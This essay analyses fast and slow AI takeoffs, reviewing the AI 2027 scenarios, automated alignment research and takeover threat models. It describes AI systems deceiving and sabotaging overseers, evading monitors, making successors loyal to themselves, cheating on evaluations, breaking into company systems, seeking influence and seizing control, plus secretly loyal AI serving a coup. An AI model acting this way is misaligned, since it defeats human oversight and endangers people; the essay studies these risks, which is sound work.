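Speed and alignment could also be related because one feature of AI affects both. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect neuromorphic AI, which imitates the brain, to be harder to understand and control than AI with a clearer internal structure. Being hard to understand might also make it less able to improve itself, so a fast takeoff would be less likely. If takeoffs were slow mainly because AI was too opaque to redesign, slow takeoffs would more often end in unaligned AI. Cotton-Barratt and Ord still suggest that neuromorphic AI may be preferable, because they consider a slow takeoff so much safer.

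Opacity may slow takeoff less than this example suggests. Today's models are also hard to understand, but AI can help improve them by writing code and running experiments, without anyone knowing exactly how they work.

Better alignment could speed up a takeoff. A company can hand over more of its research to AI that reliably does what the company intends, and spend less time checking the results. AI that cheats on experiments wastes compute and misleads researchers. An unaligned AI might even have its own reason to hold research back because, like its developers, it would risk creating a more capable AI that doesn't share its aims.

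Safety research can also directly advance capability. For one projection, Lifland and colleagues assume that devoting 25% of compute to safety research would advance capability as much as adding another 5% to capability research. They propose that companies publish the code and results of this safety work, so that a company using it to advance capability would have to share the benefits with its competitors.

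Companies may also respond to safer AI by racing harder. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would reduce the risk from 75% to 63% if the companies didn't change speed. But because the danger is lower, they raise their research share from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. Across the larger improvements that Gan tests, the faster race cancels 26% to 34% of the gain. Better safety methods still reduce the risk in all these cases, but they also shorten the takeoff, so progress on alignment makes both fast and slow aligned takeoffs more likely.

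## Fast takeoff with unaligned AI

People who expect a fast takeoff to end badly think it would leave too little time to find out what an AI is really trying to do. Besides the feedback argument for a fast takeoff itself, their case has four premises:

1. AI systems take over AI research before anyone has verified their aims.
2. Flaws in those aims pass to the systems' successors.
3. People cannot detect and correct the flaws in the time available.
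4. The systems gain enough power to make the outcome permanent.

If takeoff is short and premises 1 to 3 hold, the result is an unaligned superintelligence within two years. If premise 4 also holds, the result is an AI takeover, in which people lose control over the future, suddenly or gradually. Someone who rejects only premise 4 would still expect a fast, unaligned takeoff, but one that people could recover from.

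In 2018, Christiano argued that AI would transform the world for years before superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that Christiano now considers a takeover possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

### The race ending of *AI 2027*

The race ending of *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, shows in detail how the four premises could fit together. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, sets out to automate its own research, using each model to help build the next, with a Chinese rival, DeepCent, close behind.

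| Model | Date in the story | Ability in AI research | Its aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Early 2026 | Makes algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast | Often tells researchers what they want to hear |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 3 times as fast | Might be able to survive outside the company, but nobody knows whether it would try |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 4 times as fast, with coding fully automated | Lies less as training goes on, or gets better at lying |
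| Agent-4 | September 2027 | About 50 times as fast | Puts success at its tasks ahead of its developers' rules |
| Agent-5 | November 2027 | Far beyond the best human researchers | Has one goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4 |

Agent-4's aims come from its training, which mostly rewards success at difficult tasks. A small part of the training rewards honesty, but outside a narrow range of questions, OpenBrain can't tell honest answers from ones that only look honest. Agent-4 ends up treating its developers' rules much as a profit-seeking chief executive treats regulations. It doesn't try to escape, because OpenBrain will let it design Agent-5 if it seems trustworthy, and it plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4.

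OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging alignment research and asks the company to stop using it. Somebody leaks the team's memo to the press. In October 2027, a committee of company leaders and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent is only two months behind. If two members had switched their votes, the story would have followed its slowdown ending. Instead, the company retrains Agent-4 a little and revises its rules, which removes the warning signs without changing Agent-4's underlying aims.

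Agent-5 soon becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials. By the end of 2027, people have probably lost their last chance to keep control, although few realise it. During 2028, Agent-5 directs the building of factories and robots. In 2029, it makes a deal with China's AI, which is also unaligned. Both governments believe the deal has ended their arms race. A single AI replaces the two AIs and kills almost everyone in 2030.

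A story like this can show that the premises are consistent with each other, but not that they are likely. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says the team had to choose one specific set of goals for the AI and thought that choice was perhaps 10% or 20% likely to be right.

### Unverified aims

An AI's aims can be unknown without being bad. Companies hire people whose motives they can't verify, and most of those people do their jobs. Current AI models mostly follow instructions. A company could let AI write code and run experiments while people checked the results, and the AI would be useful whether or not it was aligned.

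The comparison with employees fails because copies of one model share its flaws. If one researcher in a hundred were dishonest, the other 99 might notice. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which have the same aims and cooperate closely. Checking is also slow. People need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one, so a company that checked everything would lose most of the speed it gained by automating its research.

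According to Cotra, Anthropic said in a filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration by AI. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher. AI systems will therefore quite likely do most AI research before anyone can verify their aims.

It is much less certain whether those aims would be seriously wrong. *AI 2027* has numerical forecasts for compute and takeoff speed but nothing similar for alignment. In the AXRP interview, Lifland says the team's typical view at the outset was that the AI would be misaligned, and describes being "generally confused" about how likely alignment was to go well.

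### Flaws that pass to successors

If people find it hard to give an AI the aims they want, an unaligned AI might find it just as hard to pass its own aims to a successor. In the story, Agent-4 succeeds almost at once. Lifland accepts that the two problems are probably related, but says Agent-4 can put perhaps a thousand times as much skilled thought into alignment as human researchers could. It may also be easier to reproduce aims that training has already produced than to replace them.

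Even if Agent-4 failed to make its successor loyal to itself, people would not necessarily be safer, because the successor could easily have aims that matched neither Agent-4's nor theirs. Flaws can also pass from one model to the next unintentionally. If a company trains each model with the same faulty grading, each may develop the same flaw. An AI that designs the grading for its successor might repeat the mistakes that shaped its own aims.

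A better objection is that developers get another chance to fix the problem with each new model. OpenBrain's safety team wants to go back to Agent-3 and use it to build a more transparent system. How much this would help depends on whether the suspect AI takes part in building its replacement. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first model has a 20% chance of being flawed and that each aligned model has a 20% chance of producing a flawed successor. If developers correct a flaw in the next generation half the time, the fifth model has about a 29% chance of being flawed. If flawed models interfere and the correction rate falls to 5%, that chance is about 61%.

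Flaws are therefore likely to persist if a company lets the suspect AI design its own successor, but much less likely to do so if the company uses older or independently built systems instead. The second method is slower, so whether a company uses it depends on how much time the company thinks it has.

### Too little time to correct them

People could stop a fast takeoff partway through. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's monitoring finds evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned before Agent-4 builds Agent-5, and the company could switch it off. The premise that there isn't enough time is therefore a claim about what people will choose to do when the evidence is unclear and a rival is close behind.

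OpenBrain is only two months ahead of DeepCent, so it would lose its lead if it stopped for a three-month investigation. If it kept going during the investigation, the findings could be out of date by the time they arrived. Agent-4 makes about a year of algorithmic progress every week, so in three months it would make as much progress as used to take about 13 years. When research runs at only twice its old speed, as METR estimates for Anthropic, three months bring only six months of progress, so a problem is much easier to investigate early in a takeoff than late.

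Monitoring by other AI systems could save time, since they work as fast as the system they watch. OpenBrain uses Agent-3 to read everything Agent-4 writes. But Agent-4 is far more capable and knows what its monitors look for. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that a real company would miss the signs. OpenBrain's inner group has only about ten alignment researchers, so few people can follow up on what the monitors find.

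The premise is convincing for the last months of a takeoff like this one, when research moves too fast for people to follow. It is less convincing for the full 18 months, because people would have about a year when they could still investigate and stop, if they were willing to give up some of their lead.

### From research ability to power

An AI could excel at AI research and still lack the knowledge to run an army or a steelworks. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that people with long timelines often expect this gap to last, because AI would need data from fields where data is hard to collect. METR's findings at Anthropic concern only AI research, so they give these people no reason to change their minds. By contrast, Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, thinks automated research would compress so much progress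 into one year that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

If Tadepalli's sceptics are right, the AI would be less able to take control. Takeoff would also be slower, because superintelligence requires ability at almost all cognitive tasks. There is little direct evidence for or against their view. But an AI would not need to master every field to gain power. Skill in politics, strategy and computer security might be enough.

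Physical industry is a separate problem for a fast takeoff, because factories and power stations take years to build, however clever the designer. The race ending allows for this, with more than two years between superintelligence and the killing. Lifland explains that the AI waits until it is confident it can survive without people. By the end of 2028, the new factories make a million robots a month, but people built the first factories, under Agent-5's direction and with money from ordinary investors.

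Lifland puts the point of no return at the end of 2027, before any of those factories exist. On his account, the AI gains power because people give it authority. Officials rely on its advice because it is better than anyone else's, and because they fear that a rival who relies on AI will beat them if they don't. Slow construction would therefore delay the killing but not the loss of control.

However, for two years the AI would still depend on electricity and chips that people supplied. People could cut it off if they learned it was unaligned and agreed on what to do, so the story requires that nobody finds convincing proof before then. In the story, a single American company is also well ahead of the rest, but Lifland now thinks a close race is more likely. In a close race, other companies' AIs could help watch for unaligned systems. But if those AIs were unaligned too, the systems might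 cooperate with each other, depending on how similar their goals were.

A rapid gain in research ability therefore doesn't guarantee lasting power, although an AI that people trusted and depended on could probably get it without its own robots. A misaligned AI could also hold power permanently without killing people. Lifland puts the chance that it would kill everyone below 50%, because keeping people alive would take very little of its resources.

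### What adaptiveness adds

OpenBrain updates Agent-2 every day with training data produced by the previous day's version. Real companies were not yet doing this by February 2026, but they did revise their models often. Lifland and Kokotajlo think OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were probably made by training the same base model further in different ways.

A safety test of an adaptive system applies only to the version tested. Suppose each daily update has a one-in-a-thousand chance of introducing a serious unintended aim. Even if the first version is perfectly aligned, the chance that at least one update introduces such an aim within a year is about 31%. Correction can also fail, because the system may learn to hide its faults instead of losing them.

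But developers can also retrain an adaptive system quickly. They might correct a newly discovered flaw the next day, while a fixed model would keep the flaw until they replaced it. This is an advantage if people are good at finding flaws, including hidden ones.

Adaptiveness might also speed up takeoff, because an AI that learned on the job could gather data from other fields, which Tadepalli's sceptics think it would lack. The same experience would make it better at politics and industry, and so more dangerous if its aims were wrong.

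However, the race ending doesn't depend on adaptiveness. Agent-4's aims are already wrong when it finishes its main training, and the committee could have faced the same vote even if Agent-4 had never changed after that.

Adaptiveness makes unaligned AI more dangerous, and it probably makes a fast, unaligned takeoff somewhat more likely. But a fast takeoff with AI that is both adaptive and unaligned is less likely than one with unaligned AI of any kind. Suppose that 60% of fast takeoffs involve adaptive AI, and that 60% of these produce unaligned AI, compared with 50% of the others. Then 56% of fast takeoffs would produce unaligned AI, but only 36% would produce AI that was both adaptive and unaligned.

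### How the scenario has held up

In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that 2027 was their single most likely year when they published their scenario, and that their median forecasts were somewhat later. They never presented 2027 as a firm date. Many of the scenario's early predictions are specific enough to check.

| Prediction | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
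| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its US rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| AI makes overall progress about 1.7 times as fast | About April 2027 | November 2026, at Anthropic |

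Lifland and Kokotajlo, the source of the 2025 figures, found that progress was slower overall than in the scenario but that most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on pace. One of the graders later commented on the newsletter Second Thoughts that revenue had moved further ahead of the predictions.

Some outside forecasters were more surprised by how accurate the scenario had been. FutureSearch, a forecasting group, had studied the timelines model and expected superhuman coders to take longer because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. Its forecasters found the scenario farfetched at the time, but a year later many of the predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality. In April 2026, the *AI 2027 Tracker* rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and only 4 as behind. It was too early to judge the other 22 clearly.

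The last row of the table is the most important, because the rest of the story depends on AI's effect on research. This effect was behind schedule in February 2026. By November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimates that it was five months ahead. Mowshowitz adds that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. Tadepalli, however, thinks extra compute for experiments probably explains part of the speed-up. The comparison relies on uncertain estimates from one company, so it is weaker evidence than the revenue figures.

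Reality has differed from the story in ways that could affect the outcome. The real race is closer, which puts more pressure on companies to keep going but also makes it harder for one AI to dominate. Outsiders also know more. In the story, the public first hears of Agent-4 through a leak. In reality, METR published its findings about Anthropic with the company's cooperation, though Anthropic removed much of the evidence.

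These early predictions mostly concern technology and business, so their success is weak evidence about whether an AI will work against its developers. When Claude models broke into real companies' systems in 2026, they were recklessly pursuing the tasks they had been given. Agent-4's secret plan to shape its successor goes well beyond this, and doesn't happen in the story until September 2027.

The committee's vote may be even harder to predict. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews an earlier scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 and finds that its technical forecasts held up, but most of its political, geopolitical and cultural ones did not. This technical success is a reason to take the race ending's fast takeoff seriously, but not to trust its prediction that officials would see the warning signs and vote to continue.

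## Fast takeoff with aligned AI

A fast takeoff could end in aligned AI in two ways. Alignment might be easy enough for companies to achieve with their existing training methods. Or AI might do safety research fast enough to keep up with its own growing capability. The second way requires a period, perhaps only months long, when AI is good enough to do the research and people can still tell whether to trust the results.

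### Alignment by ordinary training

One reason to expect existing methods to work is that a model that learns to predict human writing well in pretraining has probably also learned what honesty is and what people usually mean by a request. Later training only has to make the model act on ideas it already has. A more capable model would understand its developers' intentions even better, so a fast takeoff might be no more dangerous than a slow one.

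Kokotajlo and colleagues accept part of this argument, even though everyone loses control in their race ending. In their account, training a model to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant works at first, but training it to succeed at long, difficult tasks then changes its aims. The model gradually comes to treat convenient half-truths as honest, and habits that were useful for its tasks, such as acquiring resources, become aims in themselves.

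The disagreement is therefore about whether the effects of assistant training can survive increasing amounts of task training. In present models, the pressure from task training is real, but developers can often correct its effects. Nobody knows whether this will remain true as task training grows. If it does, alignment is likely in slow takeoffs as well as fast ones. If it doesn't, a company relying on ordinary training might get little warning, because an AI that was only pretending to be aligned could pass the same tests as an aligned one.

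### A chain of successors

The second route is usually a chain in which each generation of AI helps align the next. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might work. Developers first confirm that an initial AI is not scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective. Copies of it then work with human researchers to align its successor, and together they estimate the probability that the successor is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the developers put the successor to work on the generation after that. The hope is that each step in capability is small enough for the current AI to handle, even if the last AI in the chain is far beyond human understanding.

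A long series of handovers is likely to succeed only if each one is very reliable. If ten independent handovers each have a 95% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is only about 60%, as with the ten companies each trying to build an aligned superintelligence. Raising that to 90% would require each handover to have about a 99% chance of success. But the handovers may not be independent or equally difficult, and changing either assumption can greatly change the result.

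| Assumption about the ten handovers | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|
| Each independently has a 5% chance of failure | 60% |
| The same, but developers catch and repair four fifths of failures before the next AI starts work | 90% |
| The chance of failure starts at 5% and halves each time | 90% |
| The chance of failure starts at 5% and grows by a fifth each time | 24% |
| There is a 5% chance that one shared flaw ruins every handover, and nothing else goes wrong | 95% |

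Optimists hope for the third row, since each aligned AI would be better at alignment research than the last. The fourth row could apply if the difficulty of alignment grows faster than the AI's skill at it.

For a given failure rate at each handover, shared causes of failure (the last row) make the whole chain more likely to succeed, because the failures are concentrated in fewer chains. However, shared causes also make failures harder to catch. If the AI checking a successor has the same blind spot as the AI that trained that successor, the repairs in the second row won't happen.

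Shared causes can also make a 95% estimate wrong in the first place. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the next AI is scheming, and ten research papers all report that it is safe. Each would certainly report this if the AI were safe, and would do so half the time if it were scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 1 in 4,000. If all ten rely on the same assumption, so that they are either all right or all wrong, they count as one paper and the chance falls only to 11%. Bowkis and colleagues think this kind of mistake is especially likely in automated research, because copies of one model share their training and there may be too many papers for people to work out how they depend on each other.

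Bowkis and colleagues also expect people to have trouble spotting errors in the individual papers. Training rewards AI for research that human reviewers approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Some may be errors that no human would make. For example, an AI might put the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, revealing the test's purpose to the model taking it. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but in alignment research the company may already have put an unaligned AI to work by then.

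A successor could also become less safe without any AI intending it. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, repeatedly trained a model on its own safe answers to 20 harmful requests. During training, a copy of the model saw an extra word of praise, "Excellent", and the model learned to imitate that copy. Its compliance with other harmful requests rose from 31% to as much as 97%. This is a narrow failure in a fairly small model, but it shows that a safe starting point and harmless-looking training don't guarantee a safe successor. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that if an AI system changes how it chooses its successors, people must recheck any earlier guarantees.

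In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) raises a more basic objection. If people hand over alignment research completely, building the AI that takes it over is the last alignment work they do. On this view, everything afterwards depends on whether that AI and the process around it are good enough, and later handovers don't give people another chance. Conitzer considers automated alignment research better than nothing if self-improvement goes ahead anyway, but calls relying on it a "Hail Mary" approach.

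This objection is convincing against full automation. It is weaker while people can still read the research, compare it with work by other AI systems and stop the chain. The second route therefore depends on how much of the chain AI can complete before people can no longer check it.

### Whether safety research can keep pace

AI might speed up capability research more than safety research. Capability researchers can train a model, test it on a set of problems and quickly see whether it has improved. Safety researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Bowkis and colleagues think this makes alignment research harder to automate. But both kinds of research involve a lot of coding, reading and running experiments, which AI is already good at.

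Safety research can speed up less than capability research and still finish in time if less of it remains. Suppose that, at the human pace, superintelligence would take ten more years of capability research and alignment would take four more years of safety research. If AI makes capability research ten times as fast and safety research three times as fast, superintelligence arrives after 12 months and the alignment methods are ready after 16. Delaying superintelligence by four months would close the gap. If AI made safety research five times as fast, the methods would be ready in less than ten months, and no delay would be needed. Nobody knows the real numbers, and some researchers would say that alignment could take forty years of safety research at the human pace.

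The best recent evidence comes from two experiments at Anthropic. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes the earlier one, in which AI agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. People would face a similar problem in supervising superintelligence. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days on existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

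But when the researchers tried one of the agents' best ideas on a larger model with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. The agents also found shortcuts. On a set of mathematics problems, for example, the most common answer was often correct, so the agents could score well without solving the intended problem.

The second experiment is the study of ten alignment failures mentioned earlier, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). The researchers gave teams of AI agents a small model with one known fault, such as deception or giving in to a user's false beliefs. The agents proposed training methods, tested them and built on the best ones. They closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, depending on the fault. The methods also worked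 on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents did better than 28 human safety researchers, but the comparison was uneven because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

Chen and colleagues also ran a small version of a handover. They had Claude Sonnet 5 correct all ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 produced roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the safety gap. Anthropic's full alignment training, used for the released Opus 4.8, closed 72%.

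This is encouraging for both routes, because a weaker AI found the solution, which was a small amount of fairly ordinary training. But the early Opus 4.8 had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was working to improve its results on the same kind of audit that produced the 65%. The chain would need AI to find faults that nobody has measured yet. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents cannot work on a fault that is too new or rare to have a test.

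They also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, though future models might not.

### How long the useful period must last

Optimists think a few months could be enough, because AI labour would be plentiful. If a company's AI could do the work of a million expert researchers and the company used a fifth of that labour for safety, it would get 50,000 years of expert safety work in three months.

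But much of this labour might have to wait for experiments. In the study of ten alignment failures, each training run took about half an hour, so five agents could try about 150 methods in two days. Chen and colleagues warn that more serious faults may appear only when an AI works on a task for several days. If each test took three days, the same work would take five agents 90 days. More agents would help only if they had enough chips and the tests could run in parallel. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that even if alignment keeps improving, it could improve more slowly than capability.

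A useful period of a few months might be long enough to fix known faults, but probably too short to discover and fix unfamiliar ones that take weeks to appear. A fast takeoff of 18 months could include a longer useful period if AI became good at safety research early. The company would still have to use AI for safety research, even though using it for capability research would help it beat its rivals.

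### The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*

The second ending of *AI 2027* shows how a company might get through a fast takeoff with aligned AI. It begins with the same vote as the race ending, but the committee decides 6–4 to slow down.

OpenBrain first cuts the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate, so they have to write to each other in English. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. They isolate versions of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask each one the same questions about its research. Without a way to agree on a story, the copies contradict each other. The researchers discover that Agent-4 has been hiding what it learned about how AI models work internally, because it wanted to use that knowledge to align its successor to itself. OpenBrain shuts it down and goes back to older models.

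| Model | Date in the story | How people know what it is doing | Its aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer-1 | October 2027 | It reasons in English that people can read | Misaligned, but unable to plot unnoticed |
| Safer-2 | January 2028 | It also reasons in readable English | Aligned, after researchers find a better training method |
| Safer-3 | February 2028 | Safer-2 can understand it, but people can't do so directly | Aligned |
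| Safer-4 | April 2028 | People rely on tests and a safety case written mostly by AI | Aligned, though the researchers can't be sure |

Unlike the chain Bowkis and colleagues describe, this one starts with a misaligned AI. People can use Safer-1 only because they can read its reasoning. They compare that reasoning with the aims they wanted to give it and learn which training methods work. OpenBrain gives up some speed for safety, since Safer-1 makes research only 20 times as fast, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. To protect its position, the US government shuts down the rival projects of five American companies and gives OpenBrain most of their chips.

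The slowdown ending is still a fast takeoff by the two-year convention. OpenBrain automates coding in March 2027, has a superhuman AI researcher in September and reaches superintelligence in April 2028. Takeoff lasts 13 months if it starts with automated coding, or 7 if it starts with the superhuman researcher. Progress in 2025 was 65% as fast as in the scenario, and at that pace the 13 months would become 20, still under two years.

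For alignment to succeed in those few months, the committee has to find the evidence against Agent-4 persuasive, Agent-4 has to be bad at keeping its lies consistent, and researchers have to find a better training method. The model's readable reasoning also has to be reliable, but in Anthropic's worst security incident, a model's written reasoning misled the monitor. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that this ending makes optimistic technical assumptions about alignment, and that they don't recommend it as a plan.

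Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to write a good ending that didn't depend on solving alignment in two or three months, but struggled to make one realistic. A longer delay required governments to cooperate more than the team thought plausible. The team later called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, in a July 2026 proposal reported by Axios' *First look* (2026).

The slowdown ending shows that a fast takeoff can be aligned even if alignment is not easy from the start. But this route requires early warnings, leaders who act on them and a technical problem that researchers can solve in months. If any of these were missing, a company would have to depend on the first route.

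### Who controls an aligned superintelligence

Aligned AI can still serve a small group at everyone else's expense. In the slowdown ending, a committee of about ten to twenty technology executives and government officials, including the President, controls the most powerful AI.

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe several ways someone might use this position to take over a country. An executive could secretly train the AI to be loyal to them, then have it build successors with the same loyalty. A president could claim authority over military AI and order it to support a coup. A group could also keep the AI's best political advice for itself and win power gradually, perhaps without breaking any law. Past dictators needed soldiers and officials, who might refuse to obey. A ruler with loyal AI would need far fewer people, so a takeover could be easier and harder to reverse.

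Speed makes this danger worse because a lead of a few months could give one group far more capable AI than anyone else has, and legislatures and courts might not have time to respond. In the scenario, the opposition's presidential candidate wants Congress to control the AI, and the Vice President replies that Congress is too slow. Some measures that help with alignment also concentrate power. For example, merging the American companies gives OpenBrain time to build safer AI but removes the rivals that could have limited the committee's power.

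The same technical progress could help prevent a takeover. If developers can align AI to a particular person, they can probably also train it to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. Researchers who can read an AI's reasoning would be more likely to notice a secret loyalty. In the scenario, the whole committee has to approve changes to the AI's instructions, and every member can see how the others use it. Kokotajlo and colleagues still find it plausible that the committee would give up its power or that it would keep it indefinitely.

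In a closer race, several companies might each control a superintelligence, but a few dozen people could still end up in control. To prevent this, Forethought recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping advanced AI available to many parties. These measures take years, so most of the work would have to happen before a fast takeoff began.

### Many decisions in little time

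Even a well-meaning group with aligned AI could make serious mistakes if it had to decide too much too quickly. Forethought thinks AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. It imagines the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The United States would have dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had about 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

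Technology would speed up much more than people's ability to think, negotiate or hold elections. For the people making decisions, this would be like living through the century at its normal pace but being awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Some of their decisions would be hard to reverse, such as who may own resources in space, what rights digital minds should have and how to control new weapons.

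Forethought thinks aligned superintelligence could solve some of these problems, and that AI advisers could improve decisions. But some problems would arise before superintelligence did. Some solutions also have to come early, because people are more likely to agree to share power while nobody knows who will have it.

A superintelligence might also face choices that people can't understand well enough to guide. Conitzer compares this to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can show whether it wants dinner or a walk, but not which country it would prefer. An AI that tries to do what people intend has little guidance when they have no relevant intention. It could explain the options slowly and postpone anything irreversible, but this would be difficult if a rival with less cautious AI was only a few weeks behind.

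## Slow takeoff with unaligned AI

A slow takeoff gives people years to discover that an AI has the wrong aims, but they may not discover it, or they may knowingly keep using the AI because it is too useful to give up. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith studied the danger from power-seeking AI, which tries to gain and keep power in ways its developers did not intend. He argued that this danger doesn't require a fast takeoff, a jump in capabilities above the trend, one project far ahead of the rest, or AI that improves itself, though he didn't rule any of them out.

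He argues that if nearly all the most capable AI systems seek power in unintended ways, and those systems drive most scientific and economic growth, people will be in a weak position however long the transition took. This could happen without any single AI dominating, just as chimpanzees have little say in what happens to their forests even though no single human rules the world.

People would have time to react during a slow takeoff, but Carlsmith argues that they might keep using dangerous AI because it wouldn't look dangerous. Nobody wants an AI that visibly disobeys, but many people would want one that is extremely useful and passes its tests, even if it might seek power in some situation the tests didn't cover. He compares this to breeding chimpanzees cleverer than people, which design vaccines and business strategies in return for food. During a pandemic or a close election, somebody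 would give the chimpanzees more freedom, and those who refused their help would lose to those who accepted it.

Carlsmith expects weaker AI systems to misbehave in ways that people notice, but he doubts these warnings would be enough. As AI gets better at predicting what people will catch, warnings will become rarer whether or not its aims have improved. People can also understand a danger for decades without removing it. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on climate change in the 1980s, and the problem is still unsolved.

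### Christiano's two kinds of failure

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two ways that people could gradually lose control. One arises because trial and error works best on goals that people can measure quickly. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than the crimes it has prevented. If it trains AI to reduce the number of reports, the AI may prevent crime at first but later suppress complaints because that is easier. Similarly, companies' AI might pursue profit by manipulating customers and regulators. If investors wanted to do some good with the money, their AI advisers might only convince them that they had.

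People would correct some of these problems by improving the measures and adding new rules. As the economy became more complex, they would need AI to make these corrections, and they would train that AI on measurable results as well. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, because for a while they really would be getting richer. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

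The AI systems in this story are unaligned by the definition used here, even if none of them rebels or has a secret plan, because the police wanted less crime rather than fewer reports of it.

The other failure Christiano describes involves AI that seeks influence for its own sake. Such an AI would do well in training, since companies give more work, and so more influence, to AI that scores well. Christiano thought it very plausible that ordinary training would produce influence-seeking AI. He also thought it possible, though less likely, that training would do so almost every time, even if developers tried hard to prevent it. One reason for hope is that training changes an AI in small steps, so the AI might acquire roughly the right aims before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

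An influence-seeking AI would behave well while people could still replace it. Its incentives would change once society had become so automated that it couldn't recover from many systems failing at once. During a war or a serious cyberattack, a few systems might stop following instructions, which would worsen the crisis and lead others to do the same. People could also lose control quietly. Military leaders might give an order, find that their automated forces ignored it, and then find that the forces they sent to deal with the problem ignored them too.

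Christiano expected a very fast takeoff to involve the same basic problems, but inside one AI laboratory instead of across the world. He thought faster progress would make these problems worse, but was scared "even if we have several years".

### What slow failures have to assume

Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin compared seven well-known takeover scenarios, including both of Christiano's. They call a scenario fast if AI makes a sudden leap within months at most, and slow if AI improves step by step while people lose control over years. The first two scenarios in the table below are fast and the rest are slow.

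| Scenario | How people lose control | Pressure to keep using AI | Ability the AI needs to take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sudden superintelligence | A single AI leaps ahead in a world much like today's | Matters little once the AI is in use | Extremely high, because it starts with almost nothing |
| Flash economy | Several AI systems take over whole industries within months | Strong enough to get them released | High, but they soon control a lot of industry |
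| Measurable goals (Christiano) | People delegate decisions until they no longer steer society | Quite strong | None |
| Faked results | AI learns to deceive the people and sensors that check it, then seizes control of them | Fairly strong, despite small disasters | High, but it already runs factories and infrastructure |
| Production web | AI-run companies maximise output and use up resources that people need | Very strong | Somewhat lower than for faked results |
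| Influence-seeking (Christiano) | AI systems turn on people during a crisis | Strong | Enough to defeat a weakened society |
| Slow start, decisive lead | One project gradually pulls ahead and defeats everyone else | A race between projects | Very high, because it has to beat other advanced AI |

Most of the slow scenarios require less capable AI than a sudden takeover does, because people have already given the AI money, factories and authority. An AI that already manages a country's drones and power stations needs much less skill at hacking or persuasion than one that has to take over from inside a laboratory, which would need extraordinary skill. Doubt that any AI could outwit the whole world is therefore a good objection to the sudden takeover, but not to Christiano's story about measurable goals.

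But the slow scenarios assume more about human behavior, because they require governments and companies to keep expanding their use of AI for years, in some cases after it has caused serious harm. Clarke and Martin explain this mainly by competitive pressure. A company that withdraws its AI loses customers, and a country that does so may lose a military advantage. The firms that profit most can also afford to lobby against regulation. And the evidence may be unclear, because AI that causes trouble only after several years will look safe until then.

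Countries have shown restraint with some dangerous technologies but not others. They built nuclear weapons but did not use them in every war where they might have helped, and they kept burning fossil fuels long after they had reason to stop. The nuclear comparison fits best if a small disaster shows clearly what a large one would be like, and if the harm quickly follows the decision that caused it. Christiano's scenario, in which AI pursues measurable goals, is more like fossil fuels because the benefits come at once, while the harm is gradual and hard to trace to any one company.

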